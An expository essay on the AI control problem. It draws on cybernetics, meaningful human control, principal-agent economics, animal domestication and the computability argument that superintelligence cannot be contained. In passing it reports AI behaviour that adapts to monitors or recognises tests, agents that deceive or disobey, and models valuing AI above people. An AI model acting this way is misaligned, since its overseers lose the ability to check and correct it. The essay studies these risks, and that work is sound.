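# Can people keep control of highly capable AI systems? The limits of one agent's control over another

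## What does it mean to control another agent?

The control problem is how people can direct, correct and stop AI systems, especially systems more capable than the people in charge of them. It is a central topic of AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from AI. Researchers disagree about whether the problem can be solved, partly because they mean different things by "control". In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) collected more than thirty definitions of the problem from earlier writers. Some require only an AI that "won't want to do bad things", while others set the much harder requirement that it remain "strictly under human control".

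The word "control" also has a history outside computing. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of regulation and communication in machines and living things), described control in 1948 as the use of feedback to steer a system towards a goal. Armies use the word for a commander's authority, and management textbooks use it for the ways managers get staff to carry out a strategy. In the last two cases, the thing under control is itself an agent, meaning something that acts to achieve goals. People, companies, animals and AI systems can all be agents in this sense, and an agent need not be conscious.

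### From a thermostat to an AI agent

The simplest kind of control is over a thing rather than another agent. Suppose someone sets a thermostat to keep an office within two degrees of 20°C. The thermostat measures the air at 17 degrees, which is below the setting, so the heater comes on and the room warms. Once the reading reaches the setting, the heater goes off, the room cools and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a control loop. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides it into sensing, decision-making and intervention. It is a loop because each new measurement reflects the effect of the last intervention. If someone opens a window, the thermostat measures the colder air and keeps the heater on for longer, whereas a boiler on a timer would run for its set hour regardless.

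The heater is easy to control because it has no goals, has no model of the room or the thermostat, and always responds to a signal in the same way unless it breaks.

An owner can control a dog with the same three-part loop as a heater, by looking, saying "lie down" and looking again. But the dog has goals of its own, such as getting food from the table. It also monitors its owner, according to *Popperian Dogs*, to learn what the owner is doing now and will do next. Checking on the dog can therefore change the behaviour the owner wants to check, which doesn't happen with a heater. *Watched or not* (Mackie, Trehorel and Huber, 2024) cites experiments in which dogs obeyed "lie down" better and for longer while someone watched them, and got hold of forbidden food more often when the person turned round or left the room. *Canine perspective-taking*, a review of such studies, adds distraction and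 closed eyes to these conditions. The evidence about closed eyes is weaker. *Striking global similarities in dog–human interactions*, a comparison of five dog populations, found no sign that dogs took more food when their owners' eyes were closed (p = 0.778). But those owners were still in the room, so the result tells us little about owners who leave it.

An employee also has a rich model of the world, often a better one than the employer's. Chin and colleagues use the example of a delivery company. The company sets the route and the schedule, but the driver decides how to drive and unload, and is the first to see that a road is closed. The company influences the driver's decisions through constraints and incentives, such as a bonus for reaching a delivery target, so that those decisions tend to benefit the company. This works because the driver can predict what the company will reward.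 The same ability also lets a driver earn the bonus in ways the company doesn't want, such as by leaving parcels out in the rain.

The employer can talk to the driver, a remedy the dog owner lacks. A manager can ask whether the driver understands why a task matters, and get an answer. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that delegation between people depends heavily on such conversations and on the values people absorb through training and working life.

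Baum and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that handles the correspondence of the head of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts replies and declines meetings, at a rate of dozens of items an hour. Like an employee, it can plan and act in an open-ended setting, but it has had no professional upbringing, and nobody can be confident that a conversation will change its underlying dispositions. The head of the group could approve every action, but she would then lose the time that the agent was supposed to save. If she reviews only broad patterns, she may find a problem after the harm has happened. For example, the agent might have a sound reason for declining each meeting, such as a scheduling conflict or a peripheral topic, while its refusals over a week fall disproportionately on students who need supervision. She would never have agreed to that. Baum and colleagues therefore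 propose doing much of the work of control before and after the agent acts. The principal writes down purposes, limits, values and the conditions for handing a matter back to her, lets the agent run, then inspects what it did and revises the document.

An AI agent may also anticipate its controller much better than a dog can. Chin and colleagues report that Meta's 2026 safety policy lists awareness of tests, awareness of monitoring and behaviour that adapts to the monitor among the capabilities that could contribute to a loss of control. This resembles the forbidden-food experiment, except that an AI may recognise that it is in an experiment.

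### Control over a thing and control over what one cares about

All these cases concern power over something else, but Chin and colleagues start with goals. They define control as "the ability to set plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, together with the ability to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, or any of a set of acceptable states. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does. A person who hopes to win an honest lottery lacks control over the result even if she wins. The degree of reliability required depends on the setting. An engineer may want a machine to run 95 per cent of the time, while an artist who wants to make good work has no such figure.

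Control in this sense has four requirements. First, an agent must be able to set goals and to change them when they fail or no longer serve a purpose, as a job applicant does who gives up on one kind of job and tries another. Second, it needs a working control loop. Third, it needs what the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, which is roughly enough different responses to handle the conditions it faces. Variety here means the number of distinct states or actions available to a system. A weak heater lacks requisite variety in a blizzard, and so does a strong heater whose thermostat takes a reading once a year. Capacity that the system never uses doesn't count, so a powerful heater configured never to run at full power may also fall short. Fourth, control requires alignment. If an agent works through parts or subordinates, their goals must agree sufficiently with its own where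 the two sets of goals interact. A delivery company, for example, has no reason to care whether a driver is learning the guitar if he practises after work.

A good thermostat can use feedback to regulate a room's temperature, with more possible responses than it needs. But the person who chose 20 degrees is in control, because the thermostat never sets the goal.

The definition separates control over a particular thing from control over what one cares about, which people easily confuse. Chin and colleagues remark that a farmer who cannot cook will go hungry after a great harvest. He controls his field but not whether he gets dinner, which is what he cares about. Much of the literature on AI addresses only the first kind of control, namely whether people can constrain the AI system. Chin and colleagues want to ask about the second kind, whether people can still set and reach the goals that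 matter to them, from a reliable food supply to friendship. They think the answer could be no even if no AI system had gained control of anything.

People who worry about very powerful AI may reply that the second kind of control depends on the first, since a system that nobody can constrain could take away the rest. That seems right in an extreme case, and Chin and colleagues allow for one in which AI systems overwhelm every human institution. But they object that writers often assume one loss leads to the other without explaining how. The definition also requires more than people getting what they want. They have no more control over what they get than over the sunrise if a benevolent machine provides everything whatever they do.

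### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control by how much the machine decides, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under *explicit* control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of the highway. Under *implicit* control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. Under *aligned* control, it uses a model of the passenger to infer that he is probably looking for a restroom, and it pulls in at the first rest stop. Under *delegated* control, the passenger doesn't need to say anything, and the car stops at the gym because it predicts that a workout would be good for him.

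With each successive type of control, the car's judgement replaces more of the passenger's. This helps on a highway, where literal obedience could kill him, but it becomes a problem when the car guesses wrong. If he spoke up because he smelled smoke, the aligned car drives on towards the rest stop, while the explicit one lets him out. He then needs a way to correct the guess. Under delegated control he has no say at all, and Yampolskiy himself writes that the AI is in control.

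Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot have both control and safety. Some people will give contradictory or malicious orders if they keep control, but handing over the decisions would leave people dependent on whatever the machine decides. von Wendt and Ellen, who summarised the argument for the web forum LessWrong, call implicit and aligned control intermediates that trade control against safety "without guaranteeing either". A commenter there objected that this dismisses every intermediate option without showing that none could work. The objection is a good one, because an arrangement can serve well without a guarantee, and most passengers would accept a car that pulls over on the shoulder. But Yampolskiy deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence (a system far beyond human ability) that keeps improving itself, and he holds that partial safety is impossible when humanity's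 survival is at stake. Much of the dispute about controllability is over whether to accept that standard.

### Meaningful control

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* traces a more modest standard, "meaningful human control", to the debate over lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has launched them. The usual proposal was to keep a person in the loop. Critics objected that this might achieve little, for instance if the person's task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, such an operator has incomplete knowledge, little time and a tendency to accept whatever the machine proposes.

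*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws its account of what makes control meaningful from the philosophy of free will. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia that keeps someone indoors while a stranger needs help does not respond to reasons, and a brainwashed person acts from a mechanism that is not their own. The paper extends both conditions to the machines through which people act.

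They call the first condition *tracking*. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It would have to behave differently if the reasons or the facts were different, which a record of good results cannot establish on its own. They give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background and the husky photographs had none. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon can fail in the same way. In their account of the Falklands War, the British Navy's Goalkeeper system classified an incoming Exocet missile as friendly because allies used that type, although Argentina had fired it.

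The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what its use may lead to. The same person must also be able to see that others may rightly hold him or her to account. The condition is modelled on the case of a drunk driver, who cannot choose responsibly at the moment of the crash but chose to drink beforehand. It is not met if the two kinds of understanding are split between people. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Then nobody meets the condition, and there is a gap in responsibility even though no one meant any harm.

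Neither condition requires a person to steer the system. A car that cannot cope with cyclists may stay under meaningful control if the city gives it a separate lane. The conditions also do not require good intentions. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is culpable because he has it under meaningful control.

For AI systems in general, meaningful control means being able to direct, correct and stop a system well enough that its important effects follow human reasons and someone can answer for them. This definition goes slightly beyond the two conditions from 2018, which do not include an off switch. It includes the ability to stop the system because people's reasons change, and a system that nobody can correct or stop may go on acting on the old ones.

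### How much control, at what level, and whose

Absolute control, by contrast, is the ability to determine everything another agent does in every situation. Yampolskiy grants that people have something like it over a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe, since they can verify its code. Chin and colleagues use the term slightly differently, to mean the certainty that one can set goals and then achieve them, and they hold that no agent ever has it. Their reasons follow the four requirements: no goal is certain to be achieved, any control loop can fail, no system has a response to every disturbance, and subordinates always keep some power of their own. These limits apply to a delivery company as much as to people with AI systems, yet the company still delivers most of its parcels. Similarly, a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep at every moment.

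Control that is not absolute comes in degrees. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree, so a system meets the condition more fully the better it responds to its controllers' reasons. The degree can also differ between levels of reasons. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) distinguishes a driver's moral reasons, such as respect for the traffic rules, from strategic ones (going home), tactical ones (overtaking) and operational ones (steering). A car might slow, merge and yield perfectly but still ignore the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the research-group leader's agent had a good answer for every meeting but still failed her as a supervisor.

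Chin and colleagues express the point about levels in notation. Let *f*(*g*, *s*) take a goal *g* and a system *s* for reaching it, and return "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system reliable enough. An agent controls *g* if it has some system available for which *f* returns "yes". It can therefore control *g* without controlling another goal *h*, even when *h* is a sub-goal of *g*. For example, the company controls whether parcels reach their addresses on time, but not how the driver takes a corner.

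It also matters whose control is in question. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a self-driving car should obey all the traffic rules set by the public authority, but not every driver's private interpretation of them. If such a car will not let its passenger stop on a highway, the passenger loses a little control and the public keeps some. Similarly, a union that wins drivers more discretion may give them more control over their working day and the company somewhat less. Such trades are common, but the total amount of control is not fixed. One party can gain control without another losing it, and several parties can lose it at once.

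Tighter command at one level can weaken control at another. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls this the control paradox, and Chin and colleagues apply it to knowledge workers, who find worse solutions when managers restrict them needlessly. If a delivery company dictated every turn its drivers made, it would lose the benefit of their knowledge of the streets, and more deliveries would probably arrive late.

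## Can one kind of agent fully control a very different kind?

A delivery company leaves the driving to its drivers because they know the streets and it doesn't. Several writers have seen in cases like this a general reason why nobody can fully control a capable agent. They add that control gets harder still when the agent is a different kind of thing from its controller, as a dog or an AI system is. Their points fit together into one argument:

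1. Full control over an agent requires that the controller can predict what the agent will do, has the means to change it, and can count on the agent to obey.
2. An agent is useful largely because it acts on knowledge and judgement that its controller lacks.
3. The more an agent differs in kind from its controller, the harder it is to predict, and the fewer incentives and sanctions work on it.
4. Therefore, control over a useful agent of a very different kind is at best partial.

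"Full" control here means absolute control over everything the agent does. The first two premises are enough to show that nobody has this over any useful agent, including another human being. The third adds only that control falls further short the more the agent differs from whoever is trying to control it. The argument alone is no reason for alarm about AI, since people also lack full control over the plumbers they hire. Whether there is reason for alarm depends on how large the shortfall gets.

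Force can stop an agent from acting, but it can't always replace obedience. Suppose a general captures an enemy letter and a prisoner who can read it. The general can lock the prisoner up without his cooperation. But if the general doesn't know the language, he can't force an accurate translation out of the prisoner, because he wouldn't recognise one.

### Intelligence against obedience

Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that slavery is bad because it is cruel, but that it also contradicts itself. An owner wants a slave to be intelligent enough to help but also subservient, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener supposed that a clever Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions instead of obeying him.

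Wiener gave no historical evidence for this, and his example also supports the opposite conclusion. The philosopher may have run the household, but he was still a slave, and the law let his owner beat or sell him. His cleverness gave him influence over decisions but didn't end the owner's power. To keep that power, the owner needed no knowledge of philosophy, only sanctions that worked because the philosopher was human. Much therefore depends on whether comparable sanctions would work on an AI system.

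Wiener called this a moral problem as well as a practical one. Chin and colleagues cite a more recent version from the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022). He argues that self-control is usually good but control over others often isn't, most obviously in slavery, so some forms of control over AI may not be good either. Daniela Vacek (2023) replied that limited yet considerable control over AI is desirable.

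In *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described how distance can limit control even without a conflict of wills. Controllers on the ground can steer a spacecraft while it is close. As it flies away, their signals take longer to arrive, until corrections would come too late to help and they have to leave decisions to the craft. A signal to Mars takes about 3 to 22 minutes, depending on where the planets are, so nobody on Earth can stop a rover that is about to roll into a hole. According to an article in The Space Review, operators instead upload instructions and a plan, tell the machine to be careful, and wait for it to report back.

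The spacecraft has no wish to escape, and its designers wrote its software. It still has to act without them, because its sensor readings are out of date by the time people see them. This supports the premise about usefulness, but it also shows that the premise may pose little threat to human control. The controllers let the spacecraft steer itself, but they still control the mission, because they chose the destination and the experiments and can upload a new plan.

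Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, applies the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability of an autonomous agent to exploit almost any situation it meets, including very new ones. He compares safety attributes, which include obedience, honesty and transparency, with performance attributes, which include autonomy, creativity, internal motivation and the capacity to keep learning. He argues that even a robot waiter or nursing home attendant would need all the performance attributes, because otherwise it would need constant instructions. But an agent that can make creative plans can also deceive and disobey, and one that keeps learning may lose whatever good behaviour it started with.

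Minai concludes that designers must give up some safety for usefulness. He thinks they can achieve at most "bounded alignment", which is behaviour that almost everyone it affects finds acceptable almost all the time, though not necessarily optimal. He models the term on bounded rationality, the idea that real decision-makers settle for a good enough choice because they lack the time and information to find the best one. He says people should expect no more of AGI than of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

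Part of this argument moves too quickly from what an agent can do to what it tends to do. A nurse's knowledge of drugs makes her more useful and also better able to poison her patients, but it doesn't make her less honest. Minai's lists show that people can't rely on a useful agent being unable to do harm, so they have to rely on its dispositions, which they can't fully check. That rules out full control, but it doesn't establish that every gain in usefulness reduces obedience. His point about learning is stronger, because tests done before an agent is deployed can't guarantee dispositions that keep changing afterwards.

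### What difference in kind changes

People predict one another fairly well because they have similar bodies and childhoods and share most of their fears. Minai contrasts this with Thomas Nagel's 1974 argument that a human cannot imagine what a bat's experience is like for the bat. Even so, people can make sense of most animal behaviour. They can understand why a bee stings someone who swats at it, for example, because people fight back too. An AGI system might share very little with its controllers. It might not age or have kin, the poisons that kill people wouldn't harm it, and it might be able to copy its own mind.

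Wiener expected bad results wherever "two agencies essentially foreign to each other" pursue a common purpose and communicate it incompletely. He cited "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. He also described a bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity until its owner goes bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles that nobody will buy. A human manager on a badly designed bonus scheme could overproduce in the same way. But most managers would at least tell the owner about the unsold bottles, because they know without being told that the owner wants to make a profit.

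Difference in kind makes prediction harder when an agent is too complex for a worked-out theory, because its controller then has to imagine himself in its place. Planets are nothing like people, but astronomers can predict their positions centuries ahead because they have such a theory. AI systems are often too complex for one, but developers have some substitutes for empathy. They can run the same system a thousand times on the same task, change one detail and run it again, and examine its internal states, none of which an employer can do with a driver. Minai accepts that examining internal states is useful but expects it to give only indirect and incomplete information about alignment, and to become infeasible in very large systems that go on learning by themselves. Language models also learn from human writing and answer questions in English, which makes them less foreign than a bat in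 at least one respect. It is unclear how much this helps, since a model's fluent account of its motives may be false.

The effect on incentives and sanctions is probably more serious. A company can rely on a driver wanting wages and wanting to stay out of prison, even if it knows very little else about him. An AI system has no use for wages unless money serves some goal it pursues, and the threat of prison wouldn't deter it. The "rewards" developers give AI systems in training work differently from pay. A bonus gives the driver a reason to drive carefully without changing his aims, whereas a training reward is a score that the training procedure uses to alter the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

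### Can outsiders only disturb a self-maintaining system?

In *Autopoietic programs in an autopoietic ecology* (2025), Steven Watson and Erik Brezovec make the more radical claim that nobody can command a system from outside, according to Chin and colleagues. An outsider can only "perturb" the system, whose own organisation determines how it responds. When a government announces a reform, for example, ministries, parties and newspapers each interpret it differently. Drawing on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, Watson and Brezovec call control a fantasy that is now collapsing. They recommend "attunement" instead, which means intervening in ways that fit the system's own logic.

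"Autopoietic" means self-producing. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term in the early 1970s to describe living cells. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) quotes their definition of an autopoietic machine as a network of processes that produce components, which continuously regenerate the network and make it a distinct unit in space. A cell does this when it makes the enzymes that run its chemistry and the membrane that encloses them. A car factory doesn't, because it makes cars rather than more factories.

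Chin and colleagues reply that attunement looks very much like control. Someone who observes how a system works, shapes its conditions and reliably gets the intended result is steering it through constraints and incentives, as the company steers its drivers. They think the dispute is largely about framing, but they want to keep the word "control" because without it people couldn't distinguish a government that can steer its economy from one that can't.

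Brewing supports their reply. Yeast is a living, self-producing organism, and brewers don't give it instructions. The brewer sets the sugar and the temperature, and the yeast makes beer. Watson and Brezovec could say that the brewer has only perturbed the yeast, and they would be right in their own terms, but the brewer has still controlled whether there is beer.

It is also doubtful whether the claim covers AI systems. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) classes computers and robots with clocks, because an external agent produces and organises their components. By that classification, the claim applies to the companies, markets and political systems that use AI, but not to the AI itself. An AI system that maintained its own hardware and trained its own successors would be harder to classify. Computer scientists have tried to build machines that meet the two conditions, but *From Maps to Metabolism*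 holds that no purely computational process could meet them.

### Control inside organisations

Organisations are a good test of the premise about usefulness, because they depend on people who know things their superiors don't. In what economists call the principal–agent problem, a principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent who has different interests and information the principal lacks. The economist Kenneth Arrow distinguished between *hidden action*, where the principal can't see what the agent does, and *hidden information*, where the principal can't see what the agent knows.

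A driver's care with the parcels is a hidden action. Suppose taking care requires effort that he values at £20 a day, and raises the chance of a day without complaints from 50 to 90 per cent. The company sees only the complaints, so it offers a bonus for every day without any. A bonus of *b* pounds is worth 0.9*b* − 20 to him on average if he takes care and 0.5*b* if he doesn't, so he gains from taking care once *b* exceeds 50. The company can therefore get him to take care without watching him, but it pays about £45 a day on average for care that costs him £20. He will also sometimes get the bonus when he was careless or miss it when he was careful.

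Hidden information needs a different remedy. The driver knows whether his route takes seven hours or nine, and he has a reason to say nine. The company can offer him a choice between a fixed wage and payment by the parcel, with rates that make payment by the parcel the better deal only on a short route. A driver with a seven-hour route then reveals its length by choosing payment by the parcel. The company again pays for the information by letting him keep some of the gain. In both cases the company gets most of what it wants without predicting or observing everything the driver does.

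The economist Anthony Downs stated three general limits on control in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). His law of imperfect control is that nobody can fully control the behaviour of a large organisation. His law of diminishing control is that the larger an organisation becomes, the weaker the control from the top. His law of counter control is that the harder superiors try to control their subordinates, the harder the subordinates try to evade or counteract that control. For instance, if a ministry demands weekly reports, its departments may get better at writing uninformative ones. These are generalisations, less exact than the word "law" suggests. Counter control also depends on the controls frustrating the subordinates' aims, so it would apply to an AI system with aims that the controls frustrate, but not to every AI system.

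In the same year, Oliver Williamson modelled the idea of diminishing control mathematically in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*. His model firm has *n* levels, and each manager has *s* direct subordinates. Only a fraction α of each subordinate's work serves the superior's aims. Only the people at the bottom produce anything, and there are *s*ⁿ⁻¹ of them. The losses multiply from level to level, so the output that serves the aims of the top is proportional to (α*s*)ⁿ⁻¹. If α is 0.9 and the firm has six levels, 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of the work at the bottom serves those aims.

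The person at the top may still gain from adding a fifth handover, even with a loss of 41 per cent. With five subordinates per manager and four handovers, the firm has 625 workers at the bottom, who do the equivalent of about 410 workers' faithful work. With five handovers it has 3,125, who do the equivalent of about 1,845. The person at the top controls a smaller share of the work but gets about four and a half times as much faithful work done.

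Cost limits the firm in Williamson's model. Suppose a worker's fully faithful work brings in £200 a day, and every worker and manager earns £100. (In Williamson's model, managers earn more than the people below them, which makes extra levels even more expensive.) The firm with four handovers then makes a profit of about £3,900 a day, while the one with five loses about £21,500. So even a profit-seeking owner would stop adding levels well before control disappeared.

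In the model, losses multiply and nobody repairs them, but real firms repair some of them, for example when a director visits the depot or a customer complains directly to head office. If such checks recovered half of the loss at each handover, the share after five handovers would be 77 per cent instead of 59. The nine-tenths figure is only illustrative.

The example of organisations therefore supports the premise about usefulness and shows that people can achieve a great deal with partial control. It is much less informative about controlling a different kind of agent, because employees want money, fear dismissal and mostly obey the same laws as their employers.

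### Control through breeding and genes

Domestic animals are a better test of whether one kind of agent can control a very different kind. A farmer can't explain anything to a bull or threaten to fire it, and the bull is much stronger than he is. Fences and nose rings help from day to day, but people gained lasting control over cattle by deciding which animals bred. If farmers slaughter the bulls that gore people and breed from the calm ones, later herds become easier to handle.

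In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started to breed silver foxes for tameness alone. His colleague Lyudmila Trut reported in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999) that the tamest class of pups, which sought human contact and whimpered for attention, made up 18 per cent of the total by the tenth generation and 35 per cent by the twentieth. The team only had to measure how each fox reacted to a person and breed from the best, without a theory of how a fox experiences the world. This weakens the premise that control requires prediction, because a breeder can select for a response without predicting which animal will show it.

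Some of the tame foxes also had floppy ears or patches of white fur, which nobody had selected for. Kathryn Lord and colleagues objected in 2019 that the founding animals came from Canadian fur farms, which had bred foxes for decades, and that some of these traits existed before the experiment. Their objection doesn't change the finding that the foxes became tamer, though the founding animals may already have been tamer than wild foxes.

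Breeding has never given people full control over animals. Dogs have lived with people for many thousands of years and still take forbidden food when someone leaves the room. Breeding also worked under conditions that people can't take for granted with AI. Breeders lived through many generations of their animals and could remove the ones that weren't tame enough, and no animal understood the breeding plan and acted tame to be selected.

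Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release most of its usable energy from food, are a more extreme case. They descend from a free-living bacterium that came to live inside another cell well over a billion years ago. Over time, most of the bacterium's genes disappeared or moved to the host cell's nucleus. A human mitochondrion now has 37 genes, 13 of which code for proteins. It needs more than a thousand other proteins, which the cell makes from nuclear genes and moves into the mitochondrion. It can't copy its DNA without some of these proteins, so it can't leave the cell and live independently.

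Mitochondria show how one organism can become thoroughly subject to another without being commanded. Nobody set out to control them, so this isn't control in the sense of setting and achieving goals. The host's genes hold most of the instructions for building and copying mitochondria, so the arrangement doesn't depend on constant supervision. People also can't live without mitochondria, and this mutual dependence has made such partnerships a tempting model for relations between people and AI.

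Even after more than a billion years, hosts don't fully control their mitochondria, and the two still conflict. In most flowering plants, mitochondria are inherited through seed but not pollen. A mitochondrial gene that stops a plant from making pollen therefore doesn't reduce its own transmission, and it can spread if the plant makes more seed as a result. Such genes occur in many species, and in many of these, nuclear genes have evolved that restore pollen production.

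### Designing an agent and controlling what it does

The main objection to the argument from difference in kind is that people design and train AI systems. An employer can't change how drivers were brought up, and a farmer can only choose among the calves that are born. AI developers choose the training data and the scoring, and they can discard a version they dislike and start again within months. They may also be able to reduce the difference in kind. Minai proposes building AI systems whose architecture and drives are more like those of animals, so that people and machines can understand each other better. He also proposes teaching an agent values in stages, as parents do, before its abilities grow too complex.

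But controlling how an agent is built is different from controlling the results, as Joe Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Developers may decide every detail of a training process and still not get the system they wanted. The foxes' ears, if they were a side effect, are a small example. Minai cites a more worrying one from Mazeika and colleagues, who found that as large language models get larger, they develop coherent values that nobody chose as a training target, and that in some cases a model valued AI systems above people.

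Wiener had already rejected the idea that nothing can come out of a machine except what people put in. He described a checkers program that scored each possible move by factors its programmer had chosen, such as pieces gained and freedom to move. The program then went through the record of past games and adjusted the weight of each factor to match the games that ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours, it played markedly better than its programmer, and Wiener concluded that it had escaped the programmer's "completely effective control".

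He could no longer control or predict the program's moves, but he could predict quite confidently that it would beat him, which was presumably what he wanted. He could also switch it off. A person can control an outcome without knowing the details if the outcome is easy to recognise, as a win at checkers is. Not knowing the details is a bigger problem with a translation or a research plan that the controller can't judge.

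In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019), Dennett separates causing something from controlling it, using remote control and ballistic trajectories as examples. A person who throws a stone causes it to land where it does but can't correct its course on the way, whereas the pilot of a radio-controlled plane can correct the plane's. Developers have control over an AI system between versions, since they can test it, see what went wrong and train it again. Once the system is in use, their earlier choices still affect what it does, but they control it only if they can still correct it.

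The argument's conclusion holds because no one has full control over a useful agent. The premise about usefulness holds in every test, although it rules out control over the details far more often than control over the outcome. The premise about difference in kind is only partly right. Empathy and ordinary sanctions do weaken as agents become more different, but breeding and training can work where empathy and sanctions fail.

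Whether partial control is enough depends on how often it fails and how much harm each failure does. Minai's phrase "almost always acceptable" specifies neither. If a million AI agents each take 100 actions a day, and one action in 10,000 is unacceptable, there will be 10,000 unacceptable actions a day. If each is a wrongly declined meeting, people can apologise and rearrange it, but the failure rate would be far too high if even one of these actions could stop people from correcting the rest.

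## Does computability theory rule out complete control of AI?

The evidence about control from delivery companies and fox farms comes from experience. Some researchers claim to have firmer evidence about AI, in the form of a mathematical proof. The Max Planck Society announced in *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that a team of computer scientists had shown it would be "fundamentally impossible" to control a superintelligent AI. Their proof comes from computability theory, which studies what computers can and can't work out, no matter how fast they are or how long they run. The proof is correct, but it establishes much less than the announcement suggests.

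### Questions that no program can settle

Every program either finishes or runs forever, but for some programs nobody knows which. Suppose a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have suspected since 1742 that there is no such number, but nobody has proved it, so nobody knows whether the program would stop.

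The *halting problem* is to find one procedure that correctly determines, in a finite time, whether any given program would finish on any given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. In modern terms, his argument is roughly this. Suppose someone has written such a procedure, called Halts. A programmer can then use it to write a second program, Contrary, which takes the code of any program and uses Halts to find out whether that program would finish if given its own code as input. If it would, Contrary goes into an endless loop, and if it wouldn't, Contrary stops.

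When Contrary runs on its own code, it loops forever if Halts predicts that it will finish, and stops if Halts predicts that it will loop forever. Halts is wrong either way, so it can't exist. Running a program and waiting doesn't solve the problem, because a program that is still going after a year might finish the next day.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly sort every program into those two groups. For example, no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it accepts exactly one password. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which anyone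 can check by counting.

Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question *undecidable* if no single procedure answers it correctly in every case. Many individual cases may still be easy. For example, it is easy to tell that a program that only prints "hello" will halt.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to safety. They imagined a procedure, Harm, that takes a program and its input and returns "true" if running the program would harm people and "false" if it wouldn't. With such a procedure, people could check an AI before every run and block the harmful runs. The proof that Harm can't exist has five steps:

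1. Assume that Harm exists and gives the right answer for every program and every input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, carries out an instruction that harms people.
3. Running T on I harms nobody, because it is a pure calculation with no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T finishes, and only then.
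4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. "True" means that T finishes, and "false" means that it never does.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Nothing can solve it, so Harm can't exist.

If T searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, for instance, anyone who could tell whether HaltHarm was dangerous could also settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to prove or disprove for nearly 300 years.

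The proof does not depend on the program being intelligent. HaltHarm could be a few lines long, and the argument works equally well if the instruction at the end prints the letter A. To reach a conclusion about superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues must also assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program, and that its input, the state of the world, may contain any program. Checking what the machine will do is then as hard as checking every possible program.

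### One checker for all programs, or one proof about one program

The main reply is *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. It points out that developers only have to check the programs they intend to run, not arbitrary ones, and that they can write those programs to be easy to check. It compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

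Software engineers have proved that some sizable programs meet their specifications. In 2009, a team in Australia completed a computer-checked proof of this kind for seL4, the core of an operating system. Rice's theorem was no obstacle because the team had to prove something about only one program, which they had designed with the proof in mind.

An example from Alfonseca and colleagues has also turned out to show that people can answer a particular question without a general method. A *busy beaver* is the simple computer that writes the most symbols before it stops, among all those with a given number of internal states. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. When the paper appeared, nobody had settled the case of five states, because about 40 machines seemed to run forever but nobody had proved that they did. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that inspecting a superintelligence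 would surely be harder. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case by finding proofs that worked for those machines. People still haven't determined whether some six-state machines stop, and the five-state result doesn't make a superintelligence easy to inspect.

CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligent machine must run arbitrary programs. Turing observed that a disciplined person with pencil, paper and eraser could carry out any program. This ability doesn't make people unpredictable in principle, because they have reasons for the calculations they choose to do. An AI could likewise be powerful without running whatever code it comes across.

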